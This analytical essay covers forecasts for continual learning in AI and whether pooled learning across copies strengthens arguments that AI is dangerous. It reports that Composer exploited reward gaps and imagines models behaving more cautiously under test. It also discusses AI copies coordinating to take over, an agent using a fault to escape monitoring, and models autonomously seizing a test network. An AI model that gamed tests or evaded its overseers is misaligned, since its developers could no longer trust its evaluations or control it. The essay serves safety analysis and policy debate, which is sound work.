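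Amodei replied to Patel that adoption is fast but takes time even when a product works. Individual programmers and small startups start using Claude Code months before large companies do, because large companies need legal and security approval and have to train thousands of staff. The product is the same, so some of the delay has nothing to do with the model's abilities. But these obstacles don't explain why Patel, who needs nobody's approval, still hires human editors.

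### Serious danger

A model can be dangerous without being a good employee. Amodei told Patel that perhaps all of the safety and national security risks he had written about could arise without continual learning. The UK AI Security Institute published some strong evidence for this on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for testing attacks. This one imitated a well-protected company, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. Both OpenAI models took it over without human help in every run they completed, and carried out original security research to do it.

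The institute doesn't appear to have updated the models' weights between runs. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, so the ability came from training new models rather than from experience on that network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 per run, and anyone who could run it without safeguards could start many copies with the same skill.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the models faced no active defenders and a mistake in the setup gave them extra access at the start. Against a live security team, an attacker might need weeks to learn how the company works and how its staff respond, and models are poor at acquiring this kind of local knowledge. Continual learning could therefore make AI more dangerous in long campaigns, while a short attack on a vulnerable network may require only what the model learned in training.

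## How soon might continual learning be solved?

Published forecasts of when continual learning will be solved range from 2026 to the mid-2030s. Most of the spread comes from forecasters defining "solved" differently, and much of the rest from whether they expect AI systems to do the necessary research. The one forecast of a solution in 2026 has failed, and the later ones are still open.

Patel gave his dates in essays from June and December 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the team that wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of extremely fast AI progress, responded to the June essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website. Amodei gave his forecast in his February 2026 interview with Patel. In January 2026, Transformer quoted predictions by Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI.

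| Forecaster and date | Wording | What would count | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds by 2032 that AI "learns on the job as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human" | Any white-collar job; for example, after six months an AI video editor knows his preferences and audience as well as a person would | Open |
| Kokotajlo, June 2025 | "50% by end of 2028" | The same ability, which he also calls "flexible online learning" | Open |
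| Patel, December 2025 | "Labs will probably release something next year which they call continual learning" | A product that makes some real progress | Right about the progress, mostly wrong about the name |
| Patel, December 2025 | Human level "may take another 5 to 10 years of further progress" | Learning as well as a person does | Open; the range runs from about 2031 to 2036 |
| Douglas, quoted January 2026 | "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026 | No stated test | Failed |
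| Karpathy, quoted January 2026 | "three or four or five" big papers away | No stated test or date | Impossible to grade |
| Amodei, February 2026 | "a good chance that we will get there within the next year or two" | A single model that learns on the job | Open until February 2028 |

### The forecasts for 2026

Douglas's prediction was wrong, barring a surprise in the last weeks of December. "Satisfying" is a vague word, but no frontier developer appears to have announced that its main model learns continually from live use. Cursor's five-hour retraining cycle covers only programming, and an uncommon lesson has almost no effect on the retrained model. When someone corrects ChatGPT or Claude, the correction still applies only to them or their team. Anthropic may have better methods that it hasn't released, but it has published nothing to suggest that it has solved the problem.

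Patel's December 2025 product forecast did better. During 2026, companies released memory systems that revise their own notes and stores that many agents share, and Cursor introduced live training of Composer. Companies mostly used names other than "continual learning", such as "memory" and "dreaming". Grok 4.20 came closest to what Patel described. xAI advertised weekly updates from real-world use, but it hasn't shown that these change the model's weights. In August 2026, Patel still wrote about continual learning as something that didn't work yet, and he gave no new date.

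### What would count as a solution

Patel's forecasts depend heavily on the definition of continual learning. In one essay, he expected a product called continual learning in 2026 and human-level learning 5 to 10 years later. That gap is wider than the four years between his even-odds date and Kokotajlo's.

Useful learning in one trade falls somewhere between the two. In February 2026, Baseten called continual learning "essentially solved" for specialised tasks such as summarising documents, extracting data and sorting text into categories. These tasks have a fixed prompt and a well-defined output, so a company can keep collecting examples and retraining. Cursor's products would also pass this kind of test. Patel's test is much harder because the editor has to work out what to learn, without anyone specifying the job in advance or building a training process for it.

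Amodei's forecast does not specify a method. He was talking about a single model learning on the job, but the one idea he described was a longer context, which does not change the model's weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* observes that the field now largely treats continual learning as managing context. Amodei could therefore be right even if no one has found a good way to update a model's weights while it is in use.

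Patel also asked Amodei when an AI editor would be as good as a human one after six months of working together. Amodei's hunch, which he called "more like a 50/50 thing", was one to two years, or maybe one to three, and he was at least 95% sure it would happen within ten. On Patel's test, Amodei's even odds therefore fall between 2027 and early 2029, Kokotajlo's at the end of 2028, and Patel's in 2032. Even when all three forecast the same thing, Patel's date is at least three years later than the others'.

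None of these forecasts gives a date for pooling. In his August essay, Patel wrote that merging many separately updated versions back into the main model may be harder than updating one user's weights, and that "in due time that too will be solved".

### Could AI systems find the method?

Patel and Kokotajlo agreed about much of the near future. Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week, including chasing receipts and emailing people for invoices. Kokotajlo expected that in early 2028 AI would program better than the best people, and thought the two milestones roughly matched. He wrote that their only serious disagreement was about continual learning.

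He argues that once AI is better than people at programming, research on AI methods will speed up, and that AI will then take over all AI research and speed it up again. If so, an advance that seems due in 2032 at the normal pace could come within a year of AI surpassing people at programming.

Patel doubts that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn could discover how such learning works. He compared running a million copies of them to the joke about a shop that loses money on every sale but plans to make it up in volume. He also argued that companies wouldn't need to teach models to make PowerPoint slides if they expected to automate AI research soon. This second argument is weak, because companies also need products to sell in the meantime.

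Greenblatt, by contrast, thinks AI will probably automate AI research before it matches the best people at learning on the job. Models can make up for learning slowly by practising in many artificial environments, using far more data than a person sees, and learning each skill once for all copies.

In February, Amodei estimated that AI was speeding up research by 15% to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. The most detailed outside study is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that METR's team spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration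 to AI.

The estimate ranges widely, from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the data include models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the conclusion.

If the estimate is right, individual researchers must have become much faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. A model's ability depends on the amount of computing used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, so the growth rates of the two add up. If each used to supply half the growth and computing grows no faster than before, the methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

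0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2

Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3. She then assumes that better methods depend equally on researchers' labour *L* and on computing for experiments *E*:

rate of improvement ∝ √(*L* × *E*)

With *E* unchanged, doubling this rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because the easiest discoveries come first, though she considers her figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

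There are also signs that models can do parts of the research that continual learning needs. In *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold*, Linford (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra raised another model's score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing its weights. Linford also reports that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's new code, although Amodei calls the share of lines a very weak measure of productivity.

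All this weakens Patel's reply, because nothing public suggests that the models speeding up Anthropic's research learn on the job. But they work alongside human researchers who do, and who remember which experiments failed and have a sense of which ones to try next. METR measured what people and models achieve together, which doesn't directly test Patel's doubt about what models could discover alone.

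### What the speed-up does to the dates

Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times this year. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure later raised to 75%. In spring, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would value more than all its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes in August.

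METR's assessment then led to a large revision. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast, a speedup that the scenario reached five months later. They think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than use the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of this before 2029. The team also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Such AI would presumably pass Patel's test.

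These forecasts rely heavily on one report. In the team's own model, the chance of so large an acceleration by November was less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, which were the most aggressive. The model may have been badly wrong, but METR's estimate may also be too high.

Faster research would bring Patel's date closer, and a rough calculation shows by how much. If a solution is still six years away at the end of 2026 at the old pace of research, it would arrive at the end of 2032. If research instead ran *s* times as fast throughout, the wait would shorten to 6/*s* years.

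| Speed-up | Years needed | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1, the bottom of METR's range | 5.5 | Mid-2032 |
| 1.7, the AI Futures Project's estimate | 3.5 | Mid-2030 |
| 2.9, the top of METR's range | 2.1 | Early 2029 |
| 1.7 now, doubling every year | 1.8 | Autumn 2028 |

In the last row, *t* years of work produce 1.7 × (2ᵗ − 1) / ln 2 years of research at the old pace, which reaches six after about 1.8 years. Kokotajlo's date therefore requires the speed-up to keep growing or to be near the top of METR's range already. He expects it to grow, and METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

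But research on continual learning may speed up less than AI research in general. Much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, while learning on the job is hardest where nobody can easily grade the result. It also takes six months to test whether an AI has learned a job over six months, unless researchers have a simulation they trust. A method that changes a network's design may also require training a new model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added the time needed for such training to its forecasting model, which made very fast progress less likely.

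Continual learning now looks more likely to be solved before 2032 than it did when Patel chose that date. A solution by 2028 is plausible, but that forecast depends on either an optimistic interpretation of uncertain evidence or an acceleration in progress that hasn't happened yet.

### One breakthrough or many small steps

Patel expects continual learning to develop as in-context learning did. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a model could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, but that didn't solve in-context learning. GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 tokens, GPT-4 Turbo could take in 128,000 by 2023, and several models now take in one to two million. Even so, models often fail to use what is in their context. Patel thinks some company will get continual learning partly working, and that rivals will then see how it works, copy it and improve it. He therefore doubts that the first company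 to succeed will gain a runaway lead.

In June 2025, he had written that a solution would bring "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models". The two views are compatible, because a method can improve a little each year while its economic value jumps once an AI learns quickly enough to replace an experienced employee.

In *AI 2027*, continual learning also arrives in stages, though much faster. According to Kokotajlo, the developer in the scenario fine-tunes the model again every week, and later every day, using more and more data from the model's work. This clumsy method is in place by early 2027, and more elegant ones replace it around the middle of the year.

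Cursor already updates its models more often than the daily updates in the scenario, so updating often seems to be the easier part. To match the scenario, a developer would have to extend such updates to a general-purpose model and make it learn much more from each example.

In his comments, Greenblatt estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and that developers will soon train models with 10²⁷, enough for about 3,300 human lifetimes of learning. If someone found a way for AI to learn as much from each experience as a person does, using the same amount of computing, developers could use it on existing machines to produce a vastly superhuman system almost at once. He infers that matching people will probably take far more computing per experience, or else that AI will keep learning less from each one. Either would make the arrival of continual learning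 more gradual.

### What would settle the open forecasts

Patel's example of a video editor suggests a good test. An employer would hire an AI and a person for the same job, give both the same feedback for six months, and then judge their work without knowing who did which. Nobody would be allowed to build a training process for that job. The employer would also compare the AI with a fresh copy, to separate what it had learned from what it could do on its first day. The AI would have to match the person in several unrelated jobs, since Patel's forecast covers all white-collar work.

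A pass by February 2028 would confirm Amodei's forecast. A pass by the end of 2028 would favour Kokotajlo's date over Patel's, but the trial would have to start by the middle of that year to finish in time. A single result can't prove an even-odds forecast right or wrong, and Karpathy's estimate can't be proved wrong unless he says what the missing papers have to achieve.

The order of events would be a better test of the arguments behind the dates. Kokotajlo's reasoning was right if a company hands its AI research over to models that don't learn on the job, and those models find a good method for continual learning within months. Patel's reasoning was right if the models do well at other research but make no progress on continual learning, or if companies find that they still need human researchers until AI can learn as people do.

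## What does the pooling claim add to the argument that AI is dangerous?

An AI no smarter than the best people could still be catastrophic if it ran very fast, in millions of copies, and every copy knew what the others had learned. Only the last condition requires pooling. Most of the argument holds without it, because the copies' number, speed and trained skill are enough to cause many kinds of harm. Pooling would mainly help copies adapt together to situations their training didn't cover. It would also make AI harder to test, since the model in use would keep changing.

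### Which versions of the argument need pooling

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists advantages that digital minds could have over people (reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*). One is speed, since a microprocessor runs about ten million times as fast as a neuron can fire. Another is that software can fill the available hardware with copies that already know what the original knew, whereas a child is born without its parents' knowledge. Bostrom also describes a "copy clan", a group of almost identical programs that share a goal and so avoid the conflicts of human organisations. None of these advantages requires a copy to learn anything after it is created.

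Bostrom illustrates memory sharing with a billion copies that regularly synchronise their databases, so that all of them "know everything that any instance learned during the previous hour". Shared notes already come fairly close to this for facts, but Bostrom also includes skills, which notes convey less well.

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) also distinguishes copying a mind from sharing skills between minds. To show how far copying could go, Sotala considered a digital mind that hijacked about 350,000 personal computers, as many as the largest networks of infected machines then known. If future computers were a hundred times as powerful, it could run 12,000 copies of itself. He also wrote that when one mind had mastered a skill, "it could share it with all the others". Such sharing depends on skills coming in self-contained modules and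 on minds being easy to modify. Today's language models meet those conditions poorly, because a change that teaches one skill can damage others.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an argument in 2022 that doesn't use pooling at all. His *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* sets aside superintelligence and asks what AIs with roughly human abilities could do if they worked together against humanity. He assumes that training the first such AI takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computers that trained it could then supply

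10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work

That is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies working for a year each. Karnofsky thinks a population of that size with human-like skills and hostile aims would be "a civilization-level problem". The copies would have to coordinate, but he suggests in a footnote that they could do this by email. He argues in this post only that AIs could win, not that they would want to attack.

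Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describes millions of copies that take in information and act 10 to 100 times as fast as people. Like Karnofsky's argument, that passage relies on copying and speed.

| Argument | What gives the copies their advantage | Does it need pooling in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom on duplication and copy clans | Skills and goals they had when copied | No |
| Bostrom on memory sharing | What any copy learned in the past hour | Yes |
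| Sotala on copying | Numbers | No |
| Sotala on the transfer of skills | A skill that one mind has just mastered | Yes |
| *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* | Numbers, resources and ordinary communication | No |
| Amodei | Numbers and speed | No |

### Taking pooling away

Karnofsky's arithmetic does not depend on the pooling premise. Even a hundredth of his 300 million copies would outnumber the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and every copy would have all the skills produced by training. The response *analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, by a self-described non-specialist, expresses doubt that huge numbers of copies are critical to Karnofsky's conclusion, but accepts the conclusion as plausible. GPT-6.2 Astra's success against a hardened test network also shows that a model can have a dangerous skill on its first day of use.

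Pooling would make it easier for copies to adapt together when conditions change. Suppose defenders block the usual way into a type of network, and 1,000 copies are looking for a new one. Each has a 1% chance of finding it in any given hour. If the copies work separately, about 10 find it in the first hour, and it takes 69 hours for half of them to find it. If they can send each other messages, at least one almost certainly finds it within the first hour and can send the rest a working program. This estimate assumes that the copies try different things. Copies with the same weights tend to have similar ideas, so a real search would probably take longer.

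In this example, the copies adapt quickly without changing any weights, because the discovery is easy to write down. Passwords, plans and the locations of unguarded servers are also easy to write down. Notes would help much less with knowledge such as how a particular security team reacts under pressure. Dropping the pooling premise therefore weakens the argument more for long conflicts that depend on judgement than for attacks on computers.

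Pooling has limits in such conflicts too. A reader who commented on Patel's December 2025 essay argued that tens of thousands of copies could together gather enough data to learn new jobs faster than people, even if they needed a thousand times as much experience. The reader made an exception for winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. Copies could practise the parts of a war that repeat, such as breaking into computers or persuading officials, but the whole campaign happens once, so they would have no earlier experience of it to pool.

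AI systems that controlled their own hardware might be able to restore pooling. In Karnofsky's scenario, they obtain servers that people can't shut down. If they also had the weights and enough suitable chips, they could collect records of their work and train a new version, as a developer does. They would still face forgetting and unreliable feedback, and each round of training would take time. Copies that could only use a model through a company's website couldn't do this.

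Frozen weights also have an advantage for an attacker. Bostrom's copy clan depends on its members continuing to share a goal. Copies that each learned from different work might come to differ in their aims as well as their skills, while frozen copies keep whatever tendencies training gave them. But copies with identical weights don't always cooperate, since two copies of a chatbot can negotiate for opposite sides if their instructions differ. And if defenders find an input that reliably confuses one frozen copy, it will probably confuse the others too.

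### One AI that learns every job

Pooling matters much more to a scenario that Patel calls a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". In most accounts of an intelligence explosion, AI systems design better AI systems. In his June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, Patel describes another way for AI to become superhuman, in which copies take jobs throughout the economy, learn them as people do, and combine what they have learned. One AI would then be learning every job in the world at once, and Patel thinks it might quickly become a superintelligence in practice even if nobody improved the underlying methods.

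In December, Patel added a mechanism that the AI researcher Beren Millidge had suggested to him. Specialised agents learn on the job and send what they learned back to a "hive mind" model, which absorbs it in batches. This is more like a training round than Hinton's constant exchange, but the agents have already learned something durable before they report back. For example, a bank's agent might have become good at investigating fraud, and the central model would have to acquire that skill without losing what it had learned from agents in hospitals.

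If copies pooled their experience, danger could come from ordinary commercial use after release. A model that was safe when tested could gain a combination of abilities that no single customer intended. For example, one agent might learn biology in a laboratory while another learned to get packages through customs quickly. Neither skill is alarming in its own setting, but a model with both could be more dangerous than either agent.

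Patel's scenario needs continual learning to work well and be cheap, which Greenblatt considers uncertain. Companies would also have to let the developer learn from their work, which many don't allow now.

Patel himself has doubts about how far the process would go. He expects the first 1,000 AI consultants to learn a great deal from their work and the next 1,000 to add less, and he questions how likely the millionth is to see something important that all the others missed. He suspects that the benefit will follow a power law, in which each further gain takes a much larger increase in the number of copies.

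He doubts that one company will pull far ahead, partly because people predicted similar advantages from chatbots' user data and from model-generated training data, and competition between the companies only became fiercer. He thinks only a complete solution that came from nowhere would be "game set match", a phrase he takes from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

This is a good reason to doubt that one company would dominate, but less of a reason to feel safe, because several companies could each have a model that had learned every job. Karnofsky makes the related point that if AIs had goals that conflicted with humanity's and cooperated with each other, it wouldn't help much that different companies owned them.

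### How much would a million copies see?

Patel's point about diminishing returns can be put into numbers. Suppose a difficult case turns up once in 10,000 job-periods, where one job-period is a month of work by one copy. If the copies encounter cases independently, the chance that at least one of *N* copies meets it in a given month is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ᴺ

If a case has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming up in a month of work, the chance that at least one copy sees it in a given month is about 10% for 1,000 copies, 63% for 10,000 and nearly 100% for a million. A person who did the same job for 40 years, or 480 months, would have about a 5% chance of ever seeing it. The table gives the same calculation for a more common case and a rarer one.

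| Number of copies | Case that occurs once in 100 job-periods | Once in 10,000 | Once in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 63% |

If a job had 100 different cases at each of these three frequencies, 1,000 copies would see about 110 of the 300 in a month, and a million copies would see about 263. A thousand times as many copies would see only 2.4 times as many kinds of case. Patel's prediction looks right for a job like this but weaker for scientific research, where a single rare observation can matter more than all the common ones.

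These figures are also upper limits on what the copies could learn together, because a copy can encounter a case without learning from it. Averaging gradients is a very slow way to learn from rare cases. Adding copies doesn't speed it up, because a rare case becomes more likely to appear but still makes up the same share of sessions. To learn faster, the system would have to identify the case as important and give it extra weight or write a note about it.

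A rare case may be an opportunity to cause harm, such as a fault that would let an agent escape its developer's monitoring. With a million copies at work, one of them will almost certainly come across it. Pooling adds nothing to the danger if that copy can do the damage alone. Even if the damage takes many copies, it may be enough for the one that found the fault to send the others a message describing it.

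### A tested model that stays the same

When a model's weights are fixed, its safety test results don't gradually go out of date as users talk to it, though the tests can miss problems because nobody can try every input. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses an imaginary coding assistant, which refuses to write malicious software when tested, to describe how this would change if models learned in use.

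Over six months, the assistant works with security researchers who discuss software weaknesses for legitimate reasons. It gets better at exploiting those weaknesses without anyone intending it, so the original test of its abilities is no longer accurate. It may also become less willing to refuse. Some users object that they need the forbidden help for their work, and most of them are honest. If 990 out of 1,000 such users are honest, a model that learns from user satisfaction is still rewarded for giving in to all 1,000, because the 10 dishonest users are satisfied too.

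The assistant might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and behave more cautiously when it gets them. Testing it more often could make this worse if it learned from the tests. These changes can happen without an attacker because a model's learned refusal of dangerous requests is stored in the same weights as everything else, so new learning can overwrite it, just as it can overwrite knowledge of arithmetic.

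*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) gives real examples of narrow training with wider effects. Rewarding a "nerdy" personality made one model mention goblins more often, and training models to misbehave in one specific way made them misbehave in others. These changes came from deliberate training by developers or researchers rather than from live use, but learning during use would create many more chances for such changes. Fazl Barez, who wrote the Oxford essay, also co-wrote this paper, so the essay and the paper are not independent assessments.

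Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing the whole course of a model's development. Before release, testers would put the model through long simulated histories with different users, pausing its learning at intervals to measure its abilities and behaviour. They would use the results to train a monitor that predicts how a model will change during use. But small differences in experience might lead to very different behaviour later. Testers could find problems this way but could not rule them out, however many histories they simulated.

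If one learning history in 10,000 makes a model dangerous, then by the coverage formula, testers who simulate 300 histories have only a 3% chance of seeing it happen. If a million copies then each learned only from their own users, about 100 of them would become dangerous. If the copies instead pooled what they learned into one shared model, there would be a single history to watch, which is much easier, but a failure would affect every user.

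The Oxford essay suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state before it needs new tests, logging everything it learns, and keeping the parts that learn separate from the parts that make it safe. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that a model could stop learning at the point beyond which its behaviour is no longer predictable, and that software could pause or reverse the learning when a monitor detects trouble. Nobody has shown that these measures work on large general-purpose models. Keeping the safety parts separate may be especially hard because networks spread what they learn so widely.

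A model's behaviour can change even when its weights don't. Pacchiardi and colleagues count saved memories as a form of continual learning, because an assistant with a year of notes can respond quite differently from the one that testers saw. Saved notes differ from weight updates in that people can read them, delete them, and run the original model without them.

### The exchange at Davos

The computer scientist Yejin Choi discussed this problem at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026), she said that machine learning students are taught to keep training and testing apart, and that mixing the two is "almost a sin". But a baby has to learn while living in the world, and she is working on ways for AI to do something similar.

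The moderator, Nicholas Thompson, asked whether a model that learned constantly would cause new problems if billions of people used it. Choi thought it could in theory but considered it far off. Yoshua Bengio, a neural network pioneer who now runs an AI safety nonprofit, then warned that after enough learning, earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore". Transformer attributed this warning to Choi, but the World Economic Forum's *Forum in Focus* (2026) also credits Bengio with raising the safety risk in her proposal.

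Choi hoped that a model which understood human norms and values from the start would build everything it learned later on them. Bengio replied that a system can understand human values and still optimise something slightly different. Choi agreed that this happens when a system pursues a single reward, and said AI should balance many values, as people do, and ask for guidance when the right answer is unclear.

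Choi's proposal might make harmful drift less likely, but somebody would still have to test whether the values had survived a year of learning. Cursor's experience also supports Bengio's concern, since Composer learned to exploit gaps in its reward while its developers were monitoring the system closely.

### Corrections spread too

Central updates can also make AI safer. If a hospital finds that its doctors have misunderstood a drug interaction, it has to retrain them one at a time, and some will forget. A developer that finds the same mistake in a model can correct it once and replace the weights everywhere it runs the model. Copies with the same weights are easier to investigate too, because engineers can reproduce a fault in one copy and learn something about all of them.

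How quickly a fault is corrected depends on how soon someone notices it, and OpenAI took several days to notice GPT-4o's flattery. A fault that appears only once in 10,000 conversations would be harder to find, but with millions of conversations a day it would affect hundreds of people daily.

People make different mistakes, so one doctor can often catch another's error. Copies of a model are more likely to share a blind spot, so asking a second copy to check the first gives less protection than a second opinion from someone with different training. Pooling would make the copies even more alike by giving them all the same new lessons, including any wrong ones.

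A developer also can't correct copies that it doesn't control. Once a company has published a model's weights, or a thief has taken them, other people can keep running the old version. If each customer's copy has learned separately, a new central model won't automatically fix the changes in that customer's adapter. Corrections spread best when all the copies run on one company's servers from one set of weights, as most chatbots do today.

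### Giving up continual learning

If fixed weights make AI easier to control, one option is to keep them fixed on purpose. Amodei raised this option in a New York Times interview with Ross Douthat (published 12 February 2026), which *Claude's constitution and other matters AI* (2026) discusses. Douthat asked whether millions of agents that started with good values could lose them. Amodei answered that today's agents don't learn continuously, so it is as if the same person were in all of the hugely varied situations they meet. He said this had made alignment, the work of giving AI systems the intended values, easier so far.

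He expected continual learning to bring new alignment problems and wasn't convinced that it was necessary. He said that leaving it out might be one way to make AI safe. He remained sceptical of international treaties to restrict AI, but thought an agreement to avoid one particular path was at least not "dead on arrival".

Amodei's proposal for an agreement to give up continual learning is most practical if his forecast is correct that broad training and long contexts can do almost everything continual learning could, because companies would then lose little. If Patel is right that most jobs require continual learning, companies would be giving up much of the economic value of AI, and any company or country that broke the agreement would have a large advantage. In either case, the agreement wouldn't remove the dangers that come from copying a skilled model, which Amodei has said could arise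 without continual learning.

An agreement would need to define clearly which updates it prohibited. Every developer trains new models, partly on old conversations, and Cursor already does so every few hours. A ban on changing weights during a conversation would not stop this. A more useful rule might require a minimum period between updates and independent tests before each release, so that testers always had a fixed model to examine. Inspectors could compare the weights on a company's servers with a digital fingerprint of the tested version, since changing even one weight would change the fingerprint. They would also need a way to detect adapters and hidden servers. The agreement would need a separate rule for shared notes, which can change what a million copies do without changing the fingerprint.
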